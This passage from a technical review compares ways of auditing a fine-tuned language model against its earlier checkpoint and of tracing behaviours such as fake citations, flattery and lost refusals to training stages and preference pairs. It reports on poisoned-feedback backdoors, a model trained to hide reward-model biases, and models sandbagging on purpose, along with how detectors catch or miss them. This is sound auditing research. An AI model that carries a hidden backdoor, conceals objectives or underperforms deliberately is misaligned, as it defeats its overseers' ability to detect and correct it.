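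The method works because narrow training affects a model's predictions almost everywhere. One test version of Qwen3 1.7B was trained on documents containing false facts about baking. On ordinary web text, its logit for "cake" was higher than the reference's at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. An increase of 2.94 makes "cake" about 19 times more likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. If the reference gave "cake" a probability of one in ten million in the middle of a passage about tax law, the trained model would give it roughly one in 500,000, which is still too rare for anyone to notice by reading the model's answers.

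Models like this are easy to diff because every training document concerns the same subject. To make the task harder, Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the baking documents, at ratios of up to two to one. They compared Diff Mining with activation differences, an earlier method from Minder, Dumas and colleagues' *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). At every ratio, a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens related to baking, and the agent described the training more accurately with those tokens than with the activation results. In Minder and colleagues' own tests, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5 once the training data was half ordinary text.

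Kocher and colleagues also ran the agent without any list, but it could still question both models. The experiment therefore measures how much the list helps someone who already has the reference. An auditor with only the final model would also lose the reference's answers.

The lists can also reveal things that nobody meant to teach. When a model had learned false facts about both cakes and Python code comments, grouping the tokens that rose together separated the two subjects. Another group consisted almost entirely of capitalized word fragments from the headings of the synthetic training documents. An auditor of preference training would want to find such side effects, including the wordiness that Olmo 3's preference pairs would have taught if the developers hadn't limited it.

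### Activations, generated text and weights

The earlier method compares activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Minder and colleagues ran two models on 10,000 web passages and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into related words. They also added this difference to the trained model's activations as it generated text, which made the text resemble the training data.

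The test covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, which had learned false facts, bad advice, a love of cats or a word-guessing game. An agent with the activation results and five questions identified the broad aim of the training in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the two models did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions. On specific details, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30 percent of the models, and the second for 1 percent.

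The exact reference did not matter much in this setting. The test models started from chat models, but the agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues used the base model as the reference instead. The narrow training still stood out, even though the difference then included all of the chat training.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the log-ratio to generate text. Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, scores each possible next token by

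log p_final + w × ( log p_final − log p_ref )

where w sets how much to exaggerate the change. Suppose the final model gives "the" a probability of 0.50 and "cake" 0.10, while the reference gives them 0.50 and 0.01. With w at 1, each token's weight is its final probability squared and divided by its reference probability, or 0.50 for "the" and 1.00 for "cake". A word that was a fifth as likely as "the" is now twice as likely. This roughly imitates a model trained on the same implicit reward with half the beta. A second rule excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the final model's first choice, which keeps out most nonsense.

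The auditor doesn't have to guess a subject, because the model generates the texts from minimal prompts such as "The" or "In", without chat formatting. Brzozowski and colleagues generated 50 texts from each of 20 test models, had a language model summarize them, and graded the summary against the facts implanted by training. The average grade was at least 4 out of 5 for 16 of the 20 models, and a 4 requires exact names, numbers or procedures. Using activation differences instead gave an average grade of 2.42 on the same models. The texts also kept mentioning Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an invented expert. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her across unrelated subjects.

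Auditors can also subtract the weights themselves. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the difference between the final and original versions of two weight matrices in each layer, and use singular value decomposition to split each difference into directions, ordered by size. They keep the top 20 directions from each matrix and record how strongly each appears while the model processes ordinary conversations. They then flag any input that takes a direction outside its usual range.

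Their main test was finding backdoors, secret phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests. Five of their models had acquired one through reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. The method flagged 99 to 100 percent of the prompts that contained the phrase and fewer than 2 percent of ordinary inputs. It can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses it, so an auditor who never enters the phrase won't find it this way.

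The four methods need different things from the two models:

| Method | Access to both models | What the models must share | Reference in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | logits or log-probabilities | tokenizer | the model before fine-tuning |
| Activation differences | weights | architecture | the model before fine-tuning, or an earlier base model |
| Contrastive decoding | logits or log-probabilities at every step | tokenizer | the model before fine-tuning |
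| Weight comparison | weights | architecture | the model before fine-tuning |

When both models share a tokenizer, they divide text into the same tokens, so each token's score from one model has a counterpart in the other. Checkpoints from the same training run normally share a tokenizer, but models from different developers often don't.

### How much does the reference itself contribute?

An agent that can query both models already has the reference, so the comparisons with such agents understate what an auditor would lose without it. A few experiments remove the reference. The most direct is a privacy audit, which tests whether a particular document was in a model's training data. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) ran this audit on two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

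For each of six kinds of text, such as Wikipedia articles and computer code, they trained a model on 1,000 documents and tried to tell these apart from 1,000 others. In each document, they masked the 64 tokens expected to be hardest for the original model to predict, then measured how much better the trained model predicted them than the original did. This measure is the same log-ratio, applied to documents instead of answers.

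The table gives the results for LLaDA. AUC is the chance that a document from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the percentage of training documents that the audit correctly flagged when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of documents from outside the training data.

| Reference for scoring | AUC | Found at 1% false alarms |
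|---|---|---|
| Exact earlier checkpoint | 0.902 | 46.6 |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 0.695 | 6.7 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 0.695 | 6.7 |
| Smaller distilled LLaDA | 0.605 | 2.3 |
| None, with a method designed for this case | 0.609 | about 3 |
| None, with the same 64 tokens | 0.562 | – |

Averaging the results across the six kinds of text reproduces the main figures, 0.902 with the exact checkpoint and 0.609 without any. On Dream, the figures were 0.942 and 0.638, though a simpler method that uses no reference scored slightly higher than the second, at 0.645. Without the reference, the audits therefore lost roughly 70 percent of their advantage over guessing. The loss is worse for auditors who must avoid false accusations, because the share of training documents found in the LLaDA audit fell from nearly half to about one in 35.

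The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of the subtraction, because it uses the same tokens and leaves out only the comparison with the earlier checkpoint. Without that comparison, a high probability may mean that the model trained on the document or that the document is easy to predict. The same ambiguity arises in preference audits when a final model favours one answer over another.

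Related models were poor substitutes, even though a more distant reference worked well for activation differences, probably because the effects differed in size. Training only on false facts about cakes changes a model so much that chat training doesn't hide it, while training on one document among a thousand has an effect small enough to be hidden by other differences between models. I expect ordinary preference training to be closer to the second case, because it is broad and its effects on any one answer can be small, but these experiments didn't test that.

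Even with the exact checkpoint, an audit can fail if training left little trace of the documents. The LLaDA audit with the exact reference had an AUC of only 0.526 when the model had made one pass through the training documents, and 0.732 after two. The results in the table come from models that had made three or four passes.

In contrastive decoding, setting w to zero removes the reference and leaves ordinary text from the final model. With the default rule against unlikely tokens, this lowered the average grade from 4.31 to 3.71 for Gemma 3 1B and from 3.49 to 1.82 for Qwen3 32B. That rule works poorly for the larger model. With the best settings Brzozowski and colleagues tried for each version, removing the reference lowered the grade from 4.49 to 3.71 for Gemma and from 4.36 to 3.13 for Qwen. An auditor with only the final model could still recover a good deal, at least from models that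 had memorized a narrow set of documents.

The loss varied more for backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan repeated their test on the five poisoned models using directions from the final weights alone. They allowed false alarms on about 10 percent of ordinary inputs, far more than before.

| Model | Backdoor uses caught without the reference, percent |
|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 7 |
| Trojan 2 | 100 |
| Trojan 3 | 45 |
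| Trojan 4 | 43 |
| Trojan 5 | 100 |

On the first model, the method did slightly worse than flagging 10 percent of inputs at random would have. An auditor could not know in advance whether an unfamiliar model was more like the first or the second, so a lack of flags would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

In at least one kind of audit, the reference adds little. *Refinement Provenance Inference* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that predicts whether a developer had another language model rewrite a training prompt before using it. The classifier combines several measurements, including the final model's confidence and how highly it ranks each correct token. Leaving out the comparisons with the base model lowered the AUC from 0.69 to 0.65 on mathematics problems and from 0.66 to 0.63 on programming problems. The other measurements apparently made up for most of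 the loss, since also removing the rankings lowered the mathematics AUC to 0.57. But the audit wasn't very accurate even with those comparisons, and the auditor still needs the base model to train the practice models that the classifier learns from.

### The case for auditing the final model alone

People use the final model, so its dangerous answers matter whether they came from preference training or pretraining. An auditor who only compared the final model with its reference would miss an inherited preference that preference training should have removed but didn't. Questioning the final model could reveal that preference.

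Some trained-in tendencies are obvious in conversation, so diffing is worth the effort mainly when a tendency is rare, subtle or deliberately hidden. The models that had learned a word-guessing game played it openly, and agents that could only chat with them did very well. Kocher and colleagues found a long list of mathematical terms in a model with a mathematics-loving personality, but that model also readily expressed this preference in conversation.

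A harder objection is that the test models were trained narrowly, and Minder and colleagues themselves warn that narrow training leaves unrealistically strong traces. They attribute this to overfitting, since a model trained on documents that all share a theme can lower its loss by leaning towards that theme all the time. Adding only one part ordinary text to ten parts false facts weakened the traces considerably. When they applied their method to broad chat training, they found little or nothing. The 91 percent success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on training like Olmo 3's DPO stage, which covered many subjects.

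Diff Mining's better results on diluted data answer part of this objection, although the dilution test used one small model and one subject. The weight comparison offers evidence from ordinary chat models. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then asked GPT-5.1 to describe what the conversations with the most extreme readings in each direction had in common. For Qwen, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. They then gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable. Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent.

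So diffing can find a habit in a broadly trained model, and a test of behaviour can confirm it. But none of the descriptions for OLMo mentioned politics, which made up 2 to 4 percent of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled. They point out that training data on a subject doesn't always change behaviour, so this might not be a failure of the method. Because the method compares the base model with the finished chat model, it also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT.

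Tests of behaviour also do poorly when a tendency is hidden. Zhong and Raghunathan tested BEAT, a leading detection method that needs only the final model's outputs, on the five poisoned models. With false alarms limited to 2 percent, it caught between 0.3 and 32 percent of backdoor uses. With a limit of 10 percent, it caught between 2 and 98 percent. BEAT had done better in its developers' evaluation, which measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. The new test used a more varied mix of prompts, including attempts to trick the model.

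Even with the reference, a crude comparison can miss most uses of a backdoor. One that measured only the total difference in activations between the two checkpoints caught 97 percent of backdoor uses on one poisoned model but 12 percent on another. Ordinary safety training had also changed how the models processed harmful requests, and the total doesn't distinguish that change from the backdoor.

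### What do the auditing games show?

In auditing games, researchers test these arguments by hiding something in a model for others to find. In the best-known game, the model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Further training then taught it to conceal them. According to Kocher and colleagues, some teams of auditors failed to uncover the biases even after tens of hours.

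Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a public replication of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. A single pass found tokens related to about a third of the 52 biases, without any questions aimed at them. On web text, the top four tokens were all versions of "AI", the theme the biases share. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth.

The choice of text affects what an auditor finds. Multilingual text produced a list full of colour words, matching a belief that reward models favour Spanish answers that mention a colour. School mathematics problems brought up "odds", matching a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who can choose the text can therefore easily try several kinds, but still has to think of which kinds to try.

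Finding a third of the biases is impressive for one automatic pass, but the tokens identified only the subject of each bias. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to biases they already knew. For example, "Kotlin" matched the belief that reward models penalize nullable types, a feature for handling missing values. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would know where to look, but would still have to ask the final model for a lot of Kotlin code and work out what was odd about it.

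In another game, auditors had to pick out two models from a group of five that were deliberately doing badly on certain tests, and say which tests. They classified only one of the five correctly. This shows how hard hidden behaviour is to detect, but not how much an earlier checkpoint would have helped.

The games therefore support starting an audit with diffing, but they don't show how much it improves the result. Measuring that would require giving some teams only the final model and others both checkpoints, then comparing how many found the hidden objective and how long they took. Kocher and colleagues didn't give their list to teams playing the game, and they include such games among the further tests their method needs. They still recommend the method as one of the first steps in any audit. That seems right to me when the reference is available, because the method requires few resources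 and auditors would spend only a few questions on a wrong lead.

### When the interface returns only text

None of the four diffing methods will work on a closed model whose interface provides neither log-probabilities nor access to an earlier checkpoint. Even the privacy audit designed to work without a reference needs the final model's probabilities for individual tokens.

Partial access is of limited help. Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, perhaps five. Diff Mining depends on increases for tokens much further down the list, such as "cake" in a passage about tax law, and the top five tokens from two models may not even overlap. Kocher and colleagues suggest that an auditor might fill some of the gaps by sampling many continuations of the same text, but that would still require access to both models. Brzozowski and colleagues say their method doesn't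 apply to such interfaces.

An auditor who has only the model's text can still measure how often a common behaviour occurs by counting answers. But if a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, the auditor would need to sample about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, even with the right prompt.

More attempts wouldn't show whether later training made a behaviour more or less common, for the same reason that the final model's log-probabilities can't. The developer could find out by asking the earlier checkpoint the same questions, and could let an outside auditor do so without publishing the weights.

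## What do researchers lose when intermediate checkpoints are withheld?

A researcher who finds an odd behaviour in a language model usually wants to know what caused it. If the developer has released a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, the researcher can run the same test on all of them to see where the behaviour appeared (stage attribution). If the training data is also available, the researcher may be able to find the examples responsible (data attribution). Researchers have done both with Ai2's models, but they can do neither with only a finished model.

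### Where Olmo's values changed

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) tested five checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B: the base model, the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint (from which the Instruct model's SFT started), the Instruct SFT checkpoint, the DPO checkpoint and the finished model.

Sun and colleagues' test has 43,960 queries, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge model rated each answer on a scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favour of each value, and the value with the higher rating won. The researchers then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results to give each value a score.

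The scores changed most during the Instruct model's SFT and during DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. Scores for values connected with safety, such as age-appropriateness, rose during SFT, whose training data included examples written for safety. DPO partly reversed this increase, while scores for values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose. The finished model gives safety a fairly low priority, so someone who tested only that model might wrongly conclude that Ai2 had neglected safety training.

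Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ettinger and colleagues also had a language model grade chat answers during reinforcement learning.

The 265 scores are far from independent, because the answers that express certain values most strongly in this test are refusals. For example, a model shows respect for intellectual property by declining the request. A model that refuses less often therefore scores lower on many values at once, and Sun and colleagues found that this accounted for most of the change during DPO. In a second version of the test, which they wrote to avoid refusals, value changes were still related to refusal, though less closely, so DPO may also have changed how the model handles safety more broadly.

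### Why closed models can't support this kind of study

Preference training is an obvious possible cause when a model invents citations, because an answer with sources looks better to a judge who doesn't check them. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

The design compares each trained model with its base model. Developers of closed models don't release the base model, and using another developer's would mix the effect of training with every other difference between the two models. Naboulsi therefore used twelve open checkpoints: the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Tulu 3 8B, Tulu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Each checkpoint answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine under four prompts.

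On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent for the base models to 56.7 percent for the finished ones. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication after SFT were 10 times those of the base models. They were 17 times the base models' odds after DPO, and the same after the final stage. Preference training may have added to the rise, but it can't have been the main cause, because most of the rise had happened by the end of SFT.

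Fabrication rose about as steeply for obscure works as for well-known ones. Naboulsi had predicted a steeper rise for the obscure works, where a model is less likely to recall a real citation and more likely to invent one. After Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the estimated rise was slightly steeper for the well-known works.

The base models' fabrication rate is low partly because they seldom cite anything. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in 5 percent of its answers, compared with 76 percent for the finished model. A model that has learned to follow instructions will produce citations when asked, including false ones, and Naboulsi accepts that this could explain the results even if training did not reward fabrication. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate from 34 to 74 percent in the trained checkpoints and lowered it from 9 to 1 percent in three base models. But the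 rate rose in a fourth base model, Qwen2.5 72B, as it had in the trained models. If Naboulsi had used only one base model for comparison, the conclusion would have depended on which one.

### Does preference training usually change values?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, reached a different conclusion from the Olmo study. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models themselves, saved intermediate checkpoints, and asked each checkpoint about topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT set the models' positions, often very early. For instance, SFT on one dataset raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. DPO on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, then changed the share of supportive, neutral or opposing answers by at most 13 points on the three topics they tabulate.

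Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect of preference training on the models' values to the data, since the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When they built pairs with a clear contrast, preference training did change the models' values. Olmo's results probably differ because some of its pairs set an answer that complies against one that refuses.

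The training stage that matters also varies with the behaviour. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studied how models choose between risky options and found no systematic change in Olmo 3 during DPO or reinforcement learning. The Instruct and reasoning models already differed after SFT.

Even with every checkpoint, comparing the models before and after a training stage shows only how that stage changed the model it started from. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) notes this limit in its own results on OLMo 2, which are observational and don't isolate the effect of any one training objective. The data and settings also change from stage to stage, and each stage starts from the model the previous one produced.

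In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that two groups of people answer differently, and varied the order of the training stages. The models amplified any imbalance in the data least when reinforcement learning came after DPO. They amplified it much more when the same methods were used with DPO last.

They also made eleven SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats over Republicans ranged from 0 to 99 percent. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all eleven close to 50 percent, while DPO on balanced data left them near where they started. The DPO formula predicts this, since balanced pairs leave the reference checkpoint's odds unchanged. A researcher who saw only a finished model could easily attribute its bias to the balanced DPO data when SFT had produced it.

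### From the stage to the preference pairs

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a behavior change from a training stage to that stage's data. They noticed that when certain harmful requests came with an ordinary instruction about how to write the answer, the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B refused but the DPO checkpoint complied. Without the instruction, both checkpoints refused.

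To find the cause, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently. They ran both answers to each prompt through the SFT checkpoint and subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. Averaging these differences gave a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They then ran every preference pair through the same checkpoint, subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

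A close match doesn't prove that a pair caused anything, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the original dataset of 378,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

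Removing the top-ranked pairs did not measurably harm mathematics, instruction following or the handling of harmless requests. Swapping the labels lowered the mathematics score slightly. The ranking also beat a language model judge and a gradient-based method, except when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

These results show that the pairs contributed to the behaviour, but the pairs don't fully explain it. The dataset also contained pairs that trained the opposite behaviour, in which the preferred answer was a refusal. Sun and colleagues raise this as a general problem with data attribution. Some pair will always rank highest for any behaviour, and the ranking doesn't explain why the lowest-ranked pairs failed to outweigh it.

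### Predicting a change before training

Sun and colleagues therefore tried to predict how training on a whole dataset would change a model's values. They represented each preference pair by the same kind of activation difference, and each value by a direction calculated from the sample answers in their test. Their prediction for each value was the average match between the pairs and that value's direction. For Olmo's DPO stage, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Predictions from one percent of the data were similar.

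In their fuller account, they nevertheless call their prediction results "somewhat inconclusive". Because so many values rise and fall with refusal, a method that detected only whether the pairs discouraged refusal could predict much of the pattern. Their method sometimes did better than a ranking based on refusal alone and, unlike that ranking, can predict the direction of the change.

One of the method's failures shows why researchers need the starting checkpoint even when they have all the data. In a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but DPO made Olmo less safe. The preferred answers were still much less safe than what the SFT checkpoint would have written. Researchers couldn't have discovered this from the pairs alone, without the SFT checkpoint to compare them with.

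Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made more detailed predictions for Dolci, the preference dataset behind Olmo 3 Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. They grouped related features and counted how often each group appeared in preferred and rejected answers. If a concept is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones within some part of the data, DPO should strengthen it.

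They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on Ai2's data. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in how much the groups of features changed during DPO. Narrower predictions, about how the model would answer one particular kind of prompt, explained 58 percent. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the method might do worse on other prompts.

One prediction was that the model would refuse less. Bhalla and colleagues confirmed it with standard safety tests on two Llama and two Olmo models, with between 7 and 70 billion weights. All four refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. They also refused fewer harmless ones, which was an improvement.

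Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces the harmful part to pairs in which the preferred answer often complies with a dangerous request presented as fiction, while the rejected answer refuses. Some of these pairs may come from those in which Olmo's developers always preferred a larger model's answer to a smaller model's. Those pairs taught compliance whenever the larger model complied and the smaller one refused.

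Bhalla and colleagues then tried to get the benefits of DPO without the loss of safety. Removing the pairs responsible was one method. Another was to adjust the reward directly:

new reward = r(x, y) − λ × s(x, y)

where s measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the pairs teach that complying with some harmful request is worth one point more than refusing. Removing them brings the difference to zero, but subtracting two points from every answer that complies makes refusing better by one point. This was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the improvement in general ability.

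Narrower behaviours were harder to fix. After DPO, the Llama model gave many more web links in reply to sensitive questions, and almost all were invented. It also flattered people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. The researchers' methods reduced such behaviours on average, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the links, and it was partial. When they removed the pairs that rewarded a questionable kind of fan fiction, DPO still made it more common. The SFT data contained many more examples of it, so DPO had probably strengthened a tendency the model already had.

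Data attribution has generally worked less well for SFT. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports an attempt to remove various behaviours from an SFT version of Olmo 3 7B by finding and deleting the training examples responsible. For most behaviours, no method worked better than deleting examples at random. For instance, fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained the words needed to tell users that their feelings are valid, but deleting 10 percent of the data, chosen to reduce this behaviour, didn't make the model say it any less. Refusal was an exception, but it may be an easy behaviour to trace, since the clearest successes on DPO data also involve refusal.

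### Checkpoints, data or retraining?

Only some of these results depended on checkpoints that a developer had released.

| Result | Checkpoints | Preference data | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related values fell during DPO | before and after DPO | no | no |
| Most of the rise in fake citations came by SFT | base and every later stage | no | no |
| Predicted value changes from Olmo's pairs | SFT, and DPO to check | yes | no |
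| Ranked OLMo 2's pairs by likely influence | SFT and DPO | yes | no |
| Showed that the top-ranked pairs mattered | SFT | yes | yes |
| Predicted the effects of Dolci on Llama | SFT, and DPO to check | yes | yes, to make the checkpoints |

Researchers need only the checkpoints and a good test to attribute a behaviour to a training stage, so a developer could allow this without releasing any training data. To trace the behaviour to particular preference pairs, they also need the data, and to prove the connection they have to retrain the model. Naboulsi attributed behaviour only to a stage, and says that showing whether a reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training.

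Bhalla and colleagues made their own Llama checkpoints by following Ai2's published recipe from Meta's base model. So researchers can still study how a dataset affects models in general without the original checkpoint, as long as the data and the recipe are public. But they can't establish what happened to a particular released model, because a new run would produce a different one. Ai2 (2026) quotes Leon Bergen of Goodfire, who said that with the originals "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Ai2 has an obvious interest in publicizing this, but the retraining experiment on OLMo 2 supports it. Without the original SFT checkpoint, the baseline and the edited runs would all have started from an approximation of it.

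### Do the findings carry over to frontier models?

Much of what researchers know about individual training stages comes from very few model families. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 partly because their stage checkpoints are public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) relies on 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 through each stage, but for Qwen3 8B it compares only the base and final models. Ai2 trained most of these models with related methods and data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed models would be.

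These problems seem to persist in larger models. The harmful behaviour that Xiao and Aranguri found was stronger in OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, and refusals also fell after DPO in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But frontier developers use their own preference data and may catch problematic pairs before training. Even in small models, further training for helpfulness doesn't always weaken safety. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety training persisted in open-weight models that use software tools, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

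The best evidence about a frontier model comes from its developer. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a Google DeepMind interpretability team applied SFT to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. Most safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and warns against applying the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

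That result fits the studies in which SFT mattered most, and gives some reason to doubt that Olmo's drop in safety during DPO is typical of frontier models. But nobody outside Google can repeat the experiment, because only Google has the checkpoints it starts from. For other closed models, outside researchers can use the work on Olmo to form a hypothesis about which stage caused a behaviour, but they can't test it without earlier checkpoints.

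## What do downstream users lose, and can a substitute reference help?

People who build on a released model also use the log-ratio, mostly as a tool. Some want a score that picks out good answers. They often lose little when the reference is missing, because they can use another model whose reference is public. Others want to strengthen or weaken the preference training of one particular model, and they need that model's own reference.

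### Judging answers and selecting data

A DPO model and its reference can together label new preference pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO model write several answers to each prompt. They marked the answer with the highest implicit reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. The preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward and adjusted the penalty until the difference almost disappeared. They then ran DPO again on the new pairs mixed with some of the original data. Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by 8.0 points for Zephyr 7B and 9.4 for a Llama 3 8B model.

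Users need the old reference only to label the first round. Chen and colleagues train with the current model as the new reference, and anyone who continues preference training from a released model can do the same using labels from another source. From the second round on, users have saved both checkpoints needed for labelling.

Implicit rewards can also help users choose which existing preference pairs to train on. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) subtracts the rejected answer's implicit reward from the preferred answer's and keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps. DPO gives little weight to pairs with large gaps, so a model should learn more from pairs with small ones. Qi, Xu and Jin measured the gaps with a Llama 3 8B model and its SFT reference. They then used the selected 10 percent of each dataset to train an explicit reward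 model from Gemma 2 2B and a chat model from Tulu 3 8B.

| Dataset | Reward model: all pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps | Chat model: all pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.1 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 78.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

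The reward model scores are RewardBench totals, and the chat scores are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. Reward models trained on the full data scored higher than those trained on the selected pairs on three of the four datasets. Chat models trained on the selected pairs did as well as those trained on the full data or better, but some of that gain came from using less data. On Skywork, training on a random tenth of the data gave better results than training on all of it. Selection added about one point over a random tenth.

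Qi and colleagues rank the gaps by signed value, so they first keep the pairs in which the implicit reward favours the rejected answer. If the selecting model misranks 20 percent of a dataset, every pair in the chosen tenth will be of this kind. Some will be hard cases worth learning and others will be labelling mistakes, and the gap doesn't distinguish between them.

Without the reference or a correction for length, selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps would favor those whose preferred answer is much longer than the rejected one, and a model trained on them would learn to be wordy. Qi and colleagues list the need for a DPO model and its matching reference as a limitation. But the model they used to select pairs was not the model they trained, so one public DPO model and its reference can serve many users.

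### Scoring the steps of a solution

An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so users can add up the tokens of a single step and score the steps of a mathematical solution separately. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that the running total has a meaning of its own. After step t it equals

β log E[ exp( r / β ) ]

where r is the reward of the finished answer and E averages over the ways in which the reference might complete it. Suppose beta is 1 and, from the current step, half of the reference's continuations would earn a reward of 1 and half would earn 0. The running total is then log(0.5e + 0.5), or 0.62. If the next step is a mistake after which every continuation earns 0, the total drops to 0 and that step scores −0.62.

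To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions. They then used the trained model to pick one of 64 solutions to each problem in a mathematics test, judging each solution by its worst step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for each model that wrote solutions.

| Score used to pick a solution | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
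|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Reference alone | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |
| DPO model alone | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| Log-ratio | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |

Dropping the reference made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reference was already good at telling sound steps from unsound ones, so subtracting its log-probabilities removed useful information. This agrees with the RewardBench results, where a missing reference hurt code and mathematics least. Someone choosing between solutions wants to know which is correct, and it doesn't matter whether the model learned to tell them apart during preference training or earlier.

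Step scores are much worse at locating errors. On ProcessBench, which tests this, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 25.4 out of 100 for this kind of model when each step is scored separately, and 23.8 with the running total.

For agents, Oh and colleagues used the log-ratio between a final model and a public earlier checkpoint to choose the best of eight attempts at each task. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3.5 9B's success rate rose from 54.7 to 62.1 percent. (They chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, though a single fixed rule also beat the alternatives they tried.)

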